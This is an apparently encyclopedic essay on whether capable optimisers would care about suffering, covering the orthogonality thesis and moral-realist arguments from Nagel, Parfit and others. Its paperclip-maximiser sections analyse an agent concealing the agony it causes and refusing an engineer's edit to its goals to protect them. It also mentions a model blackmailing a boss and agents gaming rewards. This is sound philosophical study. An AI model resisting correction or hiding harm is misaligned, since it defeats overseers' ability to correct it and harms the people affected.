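# Can a highly capable optimiser be moved by others' suffering?

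## What does it mean for an optimiser to be moved by suffering?

An optimiser is a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that best serves its goal. A chess program, for example, looks ahead along its possible moves and plays the one with the best chance of winning. Chess pieces can't suffer, but a far more capable optimiser acting in the wider world would have to deal with creatures that can. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how knowing about their suffering would affect it. Some expect that a mind that understood suffering well enough would come to care about it, while others expect such a mind to use that understanding, like everything else it knew, for whatever goal it already had.

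The philosopher David Pearce and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a highly capable optimiser can be moved by others' suffering in the comments on LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ* in 2013. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, revived a version of the question in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggested that people feel for animals because they model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves.

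Part of the disagreement is about words, because "understanding" suffering and being "moved" by it can each mean several things. A claim that is obvious in one sense may be doubtful in another.

### Goals and capability

A chess program that looks twenty moves ahead will usually beat one that looks four moves ahead, although both have the same goal. They differ in capability, which is how well a system predicts and achieves outcomes, whatever its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" in nearly the same sense, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition is deliberately narrow. It leaves out wisdom and kindness, so whether a very capable system would have them remains an open question.

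An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. When someone takes a bus to the dentist to get rid of a toothache, relief from the toothache is the final goal, and catching the bus is an instrumental goal that the person will drop if the tooth stops hurting overnight. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does.

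A final goal need not be one that any human would recognise as worth having. Bostrom imagines artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a very capable agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might want steel, electricity and the goodwill of its neighbours, but only as means to more paperclips.

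In the simplest mathematical picture, an optimiser gives each possible action *a* a score and takes the action that scores highest:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that outcome *o* will follow if the optimiser does *a*, and V(*o*) is how highly its final goal ranks that outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes it considers possible. Capability shows in the accuracy of P and in the search through possible actions, while the final goal sits in V. Facts about suffering can enter in either place, and a good deal turns on which. (People fit this picture only roughly. As Bostrom remarks, we often do not know precisely what our final goals are.)

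### Suffering, valence and hedonic range

Suffering is experience that feels bad to the being that has it, such as a toothache that keeps someone awake all night. It differs from nociception, the nervous system's detection of injury. Pearce, in comments collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), points out that nociception and felt pain can occur separately. People with neuropathic pain, which arises from the nerves themselves, can suffer intensely even though their pain carries no useful signal. Conversely, a car's oil-pressure light registers a fault, but nobody supposes that the car feels anything.

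Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. A warm bath has positive valence and nausea has negative valence. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, calls this hedonic tone. Pleasure can shade into pain. In an example from *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the first four slices of bread are a pleasure to eat, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and eating becomes painful beyond the seventh. Valence also has a duration. The National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) describes experienced well-being, in its narrowest form, as the series of momentary feelings that occur through time, so an hour of moderate pain and a second of severe pain differ in quantity of suffering as well as in intensity.

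Hedonic range is the span from the worst to the best states that a being can feel. Someone whose medication keeps their moods between mild annoyance and mild contentment has a narrow range. Most people can feel much worse than mild annoyance, from the pain of a jammed finger to that of surgery without anaesthetic.

An optimiser need not have a hedonic range. The V in the formula is a ranking of outcomes, and a system can rank outcomes and act on the ranking without any of them feeling good or bad to it. The definition leaves open whether some optimisers do have such feelings.

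### Three people who know about the same pain

Suppose a prisoner is in hospital with a broken leg, and a doctor, a torturer and a friend all know he is in pain.

A doctor who has never broken a bone can tell from a patient's X-ray, pulse and answers how severe his pain is, when it will peak and how much morphine will relieve it. She has predictive understanding, meaning a model of his mind good enough to predict and influence it. A torturer who wants a name from a prisoner with a broken leg has it too. He can judge which movement of the leg will hurt most and how long the prisoner will hold out.

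The torturer also broke his own leg once and remembers it, so he has some felt understanding. Felt understanding means knowing what an experience is like from having had it or something like it. The doctor lacks this, however good her forecasts are. Pearce makes the same distinction using the example of a bat. A scientist might work out the whole mechanics of echolocation and still not know what it is like to perceive the world that way. Pearce thinks "understanding" should include this knowledge, and that a mind without it is ignorant of part of nature.

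The friend winces when the prisoner winces, and feels sick. This is affective empathy, which means coming to feel something like what another being feels. The friend may be a poor judge of how the pain will develop, and if he has never broken a bone, his feeling only roughly resembles the prisoner's. Unlike felt understanding, affective empathy happens now, in response to someone else. The torturer can recall exactly what a broken leg is like and still feel nothing as he looks at the prisoner's.

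Psychologists contrast affective empathy with cognitive empathy, which is working out what another being feels and is, in effect, predictive understanding applied to feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis and a general knowledge of depression. This counts as cognitive empathy, although the name may mislead because "empathy" suggests knowing from the inside how a person feels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* says that empathy is often "a relatively neutral form of data gathering", which fits the torturer's use of it.

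In general, the psychology does not show that the person who feels the most, here the friend, also cares the most. Sympathy is concern for someone whose suffering one sees as something to relieve, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its connection with affective empathy contingent. A detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough for sympathy, so a doctor who works through the night to stop a patient's pain could feel sympathy without sharing the pain. Shared feeling can also turn into personal distress, an unpleasant state that directs a person's attention to himself, and if the friend is overwhelmed, the quickest way for him to feel better is to leave the ward.

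Pearce would dispute the description of the torturer. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* he concedes that sociopaths know about their victims' suffering without caring about it, but he argues that representing another's experience is a matter of degree, and that sociopaths do it badly. In the comments on HedWeb he adds that anyone who enjoys another person's panic has misrepresented what panic is. A memory of pain, recalled in comfort, might also represent the pain poorly. This is a serious claim about minds, but if "understanding" simply meant a state that includes caring, whoever understands suffering would care about it by definition, and we would learn nothing about what a highly capable optimiser would do.

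### Ways of being moved

Whether an optimiser is moved by suffering, in the sense used here, depends on whether suffering affects its choices and why. The optimiser doesn't need to have any emotion.

A program plans a hospital's surgeries, and its only final goal is to maximise the number of operations completed each week. Plan A completes 100 operations but leaves 30 patients in pain overnight. Plan B completes 95 and leaves nobody in pain. The program predicts these outcomes correctly and chooses plan A.

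**Avoiding harm because it is useful.** Suppose that patients left in pain will complain, and that dealing with the complaints will mean 10 fewer operations. Plan A is then worth 90, so the program switches to plan B. It spares the patients only for the sake of the operations, and will go back to plan A if the complaints stop. A torturer who pauses so that his prisoner will live long enough to talk also avoids harm because it is useful. Bostrom applies the point to an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi. Promoting human welfare might be its best policy in some circumstances, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

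**Giving suffering weight for its own sake.** Suppose instead that the program's final goal counts each patient's night of pain as a loss equal to half an operation. Plan A now scores 100 − (0.5 × 30) = 85 against 95 for plan B, so the program chooses plan B whether or not anybody complains. This is a coupling, a link that makes another's state count in the quantity an agent is trying to improve. A coupling can be too weak to change the choice. If each night of pain counts as only a tenth of an operation, plan A scores 97 and the program chooses it, so an optimiser may give suffering real weight and still inflict a great deal of it. A coupling can also run in the opposite direction, as in a sadist, whose goals count others' suffering as a gain. And it can be fragile. If the friend in the ward wants only to end his own distress, the prisoner's pain stops counting for him once he can't see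 it.

**Changing a final goal after learning about suffering.** The program begins with no weight on pain, learns about what the patients go through, and ends with a weight of one half. From then on it behaves exactly like a program that had that weight from the start, so the two differ only in their history. Bostrom's closest human example is a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

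Apparent changes of this last kind need checking because an older goal may explain them. Bostrom notes that the future parent may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. He also describes agents that would adopt a new final goal so that others would trust them, in which case the change is a means to an older goal. A doctor who has always aimed to relieve pain will treat an unresponsive patient differently once she discovers that the patient can feel it, but she has only corrected P, and her final goal, V, is unchanged.

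Few people dispute that a capable optimiser would avoid causing suffering when that served its purposes. Asking whether suffering can move it means asking whether it can give weight to suffering in itself, and whether it can come to do so by learning about suffering.

### How capability might lead to care

There is also little dispute that an optimiser could give weight to suffering. In the hospital example, a designer could type in the number. The harder question is whether greater capability would lead an optimiser to give suffering weight when no designer had programmed it to. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. If it is right, we cannot count on capability to have this effect. More hopeful writers have proposed three ways it could.

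One way an optimiser might come to be moved by suffering is through reason. A sufficiently good reasoner might conclude that suffering is bad no matter who undergoes it, much as a torturer might notice that he minded his own broken leg because it hurt, and that his prisoner's leg hurts too. This works only if any good reasoner would reach that conclusion, and if reaching it changes what the reasoner does.

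An optimiser could also be moved by suffering through felt understanding. A mind that set out to know everything would have to find out what agony is like, and Pearce holds that nobody can grasp that and remain indifferent. He calls a mind that grasps all first-person perspectives and all third-person facts a full-spectrum superintelligence. But an optimiser might become extremely powerful through predictive understanding alone and never acquire felt understanding.

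The third route is through how a mind is built or trained. Sutskever suggests that if the most efficient way to predict other minds is to reuse the machinery that runs one's own, some concern for them might come with the predictions. Training might also link prediction to concern without anyone having designed it to. Capability would then cause care less directly than on the other two routes, because the link would depend on how the system became capable. A different design might predict other minds just as well without it.

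## Why could perfect knowledge of suffering leave a goal unchanged?

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a mind could know everything about suffering and not care about it. Bostrom compares the thesis with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On Hume's view, a woman who learns that a stranger is in pain will help him only if she wants his pain to stop, or wants something else that helping would bring. She could learn any number of facts about his pain without coming to want it to stop.

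Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if the belief that torture is wrong gives everyone who holds it some motive to avoid torture, an agent with a strong enough desire for something else could still torture people, because the desire would outweigh that motive. A very intelligent agent might also never form the belief. Or someone might build a system so unlike us that nothing inside it works as a belief or a desire, although it steers the world very effectively towards a goal.

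In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He leaves the moral philosophy aside and asks which goals a designer could put into a highly capable system, which is mainly an engineering question.

### An agent that only counts paperclips

In his exchange with Pearce, Yudkowsky described a paperclip maximiser that has a good model of which actions lead to which states of the world and corrects it as new observations come in. It always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The design includes nothing else, and the agent feels no pleasure when it makes a paperclip and no pain when one rusts away.

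Decision theorists call V in the earlier formula the agent's utility function and usually write it as U. A paperclip maximiser takes the action *a* with the highest Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), where U(*s*) is the number of paperclips in outcome *s*.

Suppose the agent compares two outcomes with 1,000 paperclips each. In one, the people of a nearby town are in agony, and in the other they are well. Both outcomes have a utility of 1,000. The agent then studies the town until it knows what every nerve is doing, how long each person will suffer and what they would give to make it stop. Its description of the first outcome is now much more detailed, and its estimates of P are more accurate. But the outcome still contains 1,000 paperclips, so its utility is still 1,000. Learning about pain can change which outcomes the agent expects, but it has no built-in way to change how the agent ranks them, because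 pain does not appear in U.

If two plans lead to the same number of paperclips, the agent has no preference between the painful one and the painless one, so it isn't cruel either.

Yudkowsky argues that such an agent could exist because a superintelligent system could surely work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, and anyone with that calculation could connect it to a machine that carries out whichever action leads to the most. Armstrong makes a similar argument about an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. He supposes that the Oracle is connected to an AI of merely human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI queries the Oracle about each plan and follows the best one, so the pair acts as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks that such a maximiser is impossible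 must therefore think that the Oracle is impossible too. An opponent might reply that an Oracle that really understood agony would refuse to help, but would then have to explain why nobody could build one that simply answered the questions.

### When the agent would spare people

A paperclip maximiser has two plans. Plan A yields 1,000 paperclips and causes agony, while plan B yields 990 and causes none. The maximiser picks plan A.

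Now suppose plan A has a probability *q* of provoking people to fight back and destroy the agent's factories and every paperclip in them. Plan A's expected yield falls to 1,000 × (1 − *q*), which equals plan B's yield of 990 when *q* is 1%. The agent therefore switches to B if *q* rises above 1%, and returns to A if *q* falls below 1%.

Knowledge of suffering matters a great deal to this choice, because to estimate *q* the agent has to know how much plan A would hurt, who would hear about it and how angry they would be. But the same knowledge can also help it lower the risk while still causing the suffering. Suppose that *q* is 3%, so plan A is worth 970 and the agent picks B. It then thinks of plan C, which is plan A with five paperclips' worth of wire used to keep the agony secret. Plan C yields 995 paperclips and carries a risk of only 0.2%, so it is worth 995 × 0.998, or about 993. The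 agent switches to C, which causes the agony that B avoided. A less capable agent that couldn't have thought of plan C would have stayed with B.

A more capable agent could also find a plan D that makes 1,010 paperclips and hurts nobody. It would choose D for the extra paperclips. Whether people fare better or worse as the agent becomes more capable depends on which plans exist.

### Why the agent would protect its goal

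Suppose an engineer offers to edit the agent's utility function so that it subtracts 20 from the value of any plan that causes agony. There is no risk of resistance. After the edit, plan A would score 980 and plan B 990, so the agent would pick B.

The agent must decide whether to accept the edit before it happens, using the utility function it has now. It refuses, because the world will contain 1,000 paperclips if it refuses and only 990 if it accepts. It may know that the edited agent would be satisfied with plan B, but this doesn't change its decision because that satisfaction doesn't add any paperclips.

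Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's motive to keep its final goals from changing. Agents with almost any final goal would have this motive, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. The motive also applies to goal changes that look like learning. Pearce believes that feeling agony would make a paperclip maximiser care about agony. If the maximiser expected this too, it would have a reason never to find out what agony is like.

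There are exceptions. Suppose people can read the agent's goals and will attack any agent whose goals would allow plan A, and that such an attack has a 3% chance of destroying everything. Refusing the edit is now worth at most 970 paperclips and accepting it is worth 990, so the agent accepts. From then on it gives agony weight for its own sake, and it would resist changing back for the same reason as before. Bostrom also points out that storing and processing a complicated goal takes resources, so an agent might delete a part it expects to use rarely. For example, an agent that gave some weight to the pain of a very rare animal might drop that weight to save memory.

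The argument gives the agent a reason to protect its goal, but the agent may not succeed. An engineer might change the goal without asking the agent. Bostrom also notes that people often let their own final goals drift.

### What the thesis claims

Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex for it to handle. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal, including making paperclips.

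A designer can easily change the goal of an agent with a separate utility function by replacing that function. Neural networks and people have no such replaceable part, but Armstrong thinks the thesis holds for them too, and part of his argument is about threats. Someone with a gun to her head might put all her ability into filing papers or assembling cars without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could build a similar threat into a single system, where a simple part checks progress towards the goal and punishes the clever part for falling short. The clever part would have to value its own survival above everything else. Armstrong claims only that arguments like this make the thesis more likely for the systems we could actually build, not that they prove it.

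None of this shows that indifferent agents are probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against confusing the theoretical possibility of an unfriendly AI with its likelihood. Bostrom guesses that an agent that only calculates pi would be easier to build than a benevolent one, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Armstrong expects real designers to use particular methods to aim at a small range of goals, so for them the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. We cannot work out from the thesis what current training methods will produce.

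### Discoveries that break a goal

The paperclip calculation assumed that the agent always knows what a paperclip is, but a surprising enough discovery could leave it no longer knowing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, and it can no longer tell how well any state of the world meets its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, has changed. Pearce suggested to Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser that had never felt anything would make a momentous discovery of this sort if it stumbled on consciousness,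 and he asked how its utility function could stay the same.

De Blanc proposes that the agent should translate its old goal into its new model. It looks for a map, φ, that matches each new state with the old state, or mixture of old states, that it most resembles. States resemble each other in this sense if they produce similar observations and if the agent's actions have similar results in them. The agent then values each new state as it valued the matching old one:

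U_new(*s*) = U_old(φ(*s*))

If the match is a mixture, the agent takes the average.

De Blanc tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. A simple search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent's translated goal is therefore to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

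Other goals translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the same map would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position a utility of about 0.5, though nobody decided that the middle should count as half a success. So learning can change a goal, and how the goal changes may depend on a fairly arbitrary method of translation. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

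This qualifies the claim that knowledge has no path to U, but it doesn't by itself give suffering any weight. The translation starts from the old goal, so suffering gains weight only if something in that goal corresponds to it. A paperclip maximiser that discovers consciousness might wonder whether an imagined paperclip counts as a paperclip, but neither answer will give it a new reason to relieve pain. By contrast, an agent that wants to minimise distress might always have understood distress as a pattern of screaming and struggling. When it discovers that a paralysed patient can be in agony without moving, it has to work out whether its goal was about the behaviour or the pain behind it, and it might well settle on the pain.

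### Whether beliefs and goals separate

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a LessWrong essay, Jessica Taylor objects to the idea that beliefs improve while goals stay the same. She takes two versions of the orthogonality thesis from Yudkowsky. The weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong version adds that an intelligent agent is no harder to build with one goal than with another, except insofar as the goal itself is hard to compute. Taylor thinks the strong version is false and doubts the weak one. She also rejects the opposite view, that all goals converge as intelligence increases. She calls her position "oblique" because she thinks values depend on intelligence but are not fixed by it.

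One of her arguments starts from limited computing power. No agent in a complicated world can work through the whole sum in the formula, so a weak agent has to take shortcuts, and its preferences will often be inconsistent. It might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader could then keep charging it a small fee to swap one drink for another until it had no money left. A more capable agent has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and removing them will change what it wants.

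Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. In the example of the two paperclip plans, suppose one agent cares only about paperclips and believes that plan A carries a 2% risk of losing everything. Another believes there is no risk, but counts the agony as a loss of 20 paperclips. Both value plan A at 980 and choose plan B, so we can't tell from their choice which of them cares about suffering. We could find out by showing both agents that nobody can fight back, since only the first would switch to plan A. But Taylor shows how to construct pairs of agents that always act alike, where one considers certain states of the world more probable than the other does and values the outcomes in them proportionally less. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited computing power.

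The argument most relevant to suffering is about symmetry. According to Taylor, people who think hard about values tend to notice that cases they had thought different are alike in the ways that matter, and they adjust their values accordingly. Someone who minds his own pain could notice that other people's pain is much the same. Intelligence might lead to care in this way, but only in an agent that already minds some pain. A paperclip maximiser has never minded any pain, including its own, so it has no such concern to extend to others.

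Even if Taylor is right on every point, capable agents may not come to care about suffering, because values that shift as intelligence grows could shift away from such care as well as towards it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later essay that builds on hers, goes further and denies that a "dumb target" such as paperclips would survive open-ended reflection, but it accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. These arguments make it less certain that a paperclip maximiser would keep wanting paperclips, but we can't infer from them what it would want instead.

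### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

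Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, because people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and give it up, and a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a motive to do so. Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will normally have no reason to act on its answers or to change its goal to fit them. People seem to change their final goals, but Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which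 we don't revise, or that people may differ from AI systems in this respect.

His reply assumes that only the goals an agent already has can move it to change. This is close to Hume's view, and anyone who thinks that reason can create a motive by itself will reject it. But the example of the sand-counter doesn't show that reason can do this. A person who counts sand also gets bored and lonely, and would like to be good at something that other people admire. Any of these could explain why he stops. A paperclip maximiser has no desires besides making paperclips, so we can't infer from the human case that reflection would change its goal.

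### Whether intelligence needs values

According to Dung, a successful objection would have to show that an agent must have particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes roughly this kind of argument. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms to survive. An animal looks directly for food and danger, rather than first building a neutral picture of its surroundings and then rating what it sees. A berry's bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous.

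Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to pick out what is relevant, because there are too many possibilities to consider them all. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the world outside chess is much less orderly. An agent that tried to judge every possible consequence by the number of paperclips would never start making them. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

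Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb human values in the process. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because people have written hardly anything that would suggest it. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

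A capable agent has to ignore most of what it could think about, but the values that guide its attention need not include any concern for others. In Heylighen's account, natural selection promotes selfishness, and an animal's pain warns it of damage to its own body. Chess doesn't support his view either. Müller and Cannon observe that programs such as AlphaZero are already superhuman at such games. These programs learn which positions tend to lead to a win, so they don't have to examine every sequence of moves. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn what tends to matter for making paperclips. It would pay attention to steel prices and angry neighbours, and it would notice suffering when that was what made the neighbours angry.

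Heylighen could answer that short cuts of this sort work in a closed game but don't carry over to the open world. Dung leaves a related question open. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can train systems this way to excel at earning almost any reward, however silly. Some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles for ever because it earns points. But nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. If it couldn't, high capability would put some limits on the goals a system could have.

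Armstrong's version of the thesis is about which agents could exist, so it can be true even if the way language models are built tends to give them human values. Heylighen also doesn't claim that language models acquire these values perfectly. He accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, although he expects that developers can train models not to.

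His argument does raise a possibility that the formula leaves out. If no agent can check every step against its final goal, an agent's short cuts will determine much of what it does. A system that learned its short cuts from people might be averse to plan A even though its designers had given it no goal except paperclips. But it would make ten fewer paperclips each time it avoided the plan, and if it became capable enough to notice the loss and paperclips were still its only goal, it would have a reason to get rid of the aversion.

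## Does suffering give every rational agent a reason to care?

The paperclip maximiser ignores agony because its only reasons for acting come from a goal that doesn't mention agony. Some philosophers think that reasons don't all work this way. On their view, a stranger's agony gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, whatever else they want. A capable optimiser might then come to care about suffering much as it learns arithmetic, by working out what is true. The argument runs as follows:

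1. Suffering is bad whoever has it, so everyone has a reason to want it to stop.
2. A sufficiently rational agent would discover this.
3. A reason moves any rational agent that discovers it.
4. So a sufficiently capable agent would care about suffering.

The argument moves from premises about rational agents to a conclusion about capable ones, so it also needs the premise that capable agents are rational in the relevant sense.

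Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. It supports the first premise but doesn't establish the other two. Suffering could in fact be bad even if some very capable agents never discovered this, or discovered it and did nothing.

### Nagel's burn ward

In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, next to a groaning survivor of the same fire. The man understands why each patient's pain gives that patient a reason to want a painkiller, but he asks why his neighbour's pain should give *him* a reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy. He argues that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that this gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

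Nagel defends the first premise, which he states using a distinction between two kinds of reason. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. For example, if each person has a reason to promote his own interests, Jones may have a reason to want something that Smith has a reason to prevent. An agent-neutral reason doesn't refer to the person who has it, so if there is a reason for anyone to reduce misery in the world, Jones and Smith both have it. Nagel thinks pain gives people agent-neutral reasons as well as agent-relative ones.

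Nagel compares three views of pain. The first is that pain is not bad at all, but then nobody would have a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. The second is that pain is bad only for the person who has it. In that case, a woman with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but there would be no reason for her to have one, which he finds very peculiar. The third is that pain is simply bad. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he adds that people dislike their pain because of how it feels, not because it is theirs, and that someone considering it from outside can take the same attitude: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

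Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that two people's pains can be equally awful without either person having a reason to stop the other's. Nagel would first have to show that the awfulness of a pain matters to people who don't have it, which is the point in dispute. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several of Nagel's arguments and calls egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". Nagel admits that he finds the badness of pain self-evident, so he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it with.

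Hume imagined someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel thinks this person could be consistent and make no false predictions, and would still be unreasonable. So even if Nagel is right, an optimiser could check its beliefs for contradictions and its forecasts for errors without finding out that it should care about pain.

The philosopher John Mackie argued that we don't need objective values to explain anything that happens, so we have no reason to believe in them. Nagel replies that this is the wrong test, since a claim about what people have reason to do isn't meant to explain events. But an optimiser may use that test. To predict what people in pain will do, a paperclip maximiser has to take into account that they hate it, but adding that they are right to hate it wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. Nagel says that beings like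 us can't help asking what there is reason to want, apart from who we happen to be. The second premise requires every sufficiently capable agent to ask this too, and Nagel gives no argument that it would.

### Is it irrational to put oneself first?

Nagel had once hoped for something closer to a proof. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that someone who recognises reasons to help himself but none to help others is implicitly a solipsist, treating himself as the only conscious being in the world. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the argument in 1974, and Nagel gave it up.

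Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive it. He imagines an observer that isn't anyone in particular, controls everybody's actions and knows every fact, including what each person's experience is like. Person A thinks, "My happiness matters more because it's mine," and person B thinks the same. Both thoughts are equally real, so the observer has no reason to favour either. The observer then enters A's mind and seems to learn "I am A", but it already knew that A feels like A. Thomas concludes that it has learned nothing, and that A has no more reason to put himself first than the observer had.

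An egoist could reply that "I am A" matters to action even if it adds nothing to the list of facts. A woman with amnesia might know that Anna is booked on the noon train, but she won't hurry to the station until she realises that she is Anna.

Thomas's conclusion is also narrower than the first premise. He distinguishes having a reason to promote everybody's interests equally from treating everybody alike because there is no reason to do otherwise, and he argues only for the second. A paperclip maximiser already treats everybody alike, because it gives nobody's happiness any weight in itself.

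The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supported both egoism and universal benevolence, and he never found a rational way to choose between them when they conflicted. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that considering how these beliefs evolved favours universal benevolence. Natural selection would have made our ancestors put themselves and their families first whether or not they had good reason to, so our sense that egoism is right is poor evidence for it. Selection doesn't so easily explain why anyone would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own, so this belief is more likely to come from reasoning. They develop the case in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), named after Sidgwick's phrase for a standpoint detached from our own perspective, which they agree we can reach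 by reasoning.

Guy Kahane, in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that the argument defeats itself. Selection also explains why we think suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury tended to die. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, we have to give up this one too, and the argument loses its first premise. If we can defend the belief that suffering is bad, the argument against favouring oneself fails. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, similarly argues that an evolutionary explanation threatens benevolence as well as self-interest. Crisp (2025) reassesses the original article in a paper with the same title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and still finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism. But he recommends a more sceptical method, partly because equally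 competent philosophers disagree.

A machine with no evolutionary history might lack our bias towards ourselves, but it might also lack the horror of pain that people start from when they reason about the pain of others.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt him more and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

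Parfit thinks that this man is irrational, although he has no false beliefs, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. If Parfit is right, a final goal can be irrational, and the goal of making paperclips however much suffering that causes might be irrational too. Bostrom answers that Parfit's man could still be highly intelligent, in the sense of being very good at getting what he wants.

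The philosopher Sharon Street doubted in 2009 that the man would be irrational. She asked what his life would be like in detail, and *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes her first version of such a person, a woman called Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Street compares her to someone at war with herself. Hortense does seem irrational, but this may be because her goals change twice a week.

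In Street's other version, the man never changes his mind. Some strange evolutionary history has made him as detached as a Buddhist monk every Tuesday. He still feels pain on those days, but it doesn't distress him, so he doesn't object to a Tuesday operation either beforehand or on the day. Street thinks such a person would be coherent, and Petersen agrees. Street holds that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts from, and that there isn't necessarily anything wrong with someone whose values are strange but consistent.

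Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Street has changed the example. The man in her version doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, so he may just be avoiding suffering, like everyone else. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, with a machine that would convince him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't become detached. If he picks Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

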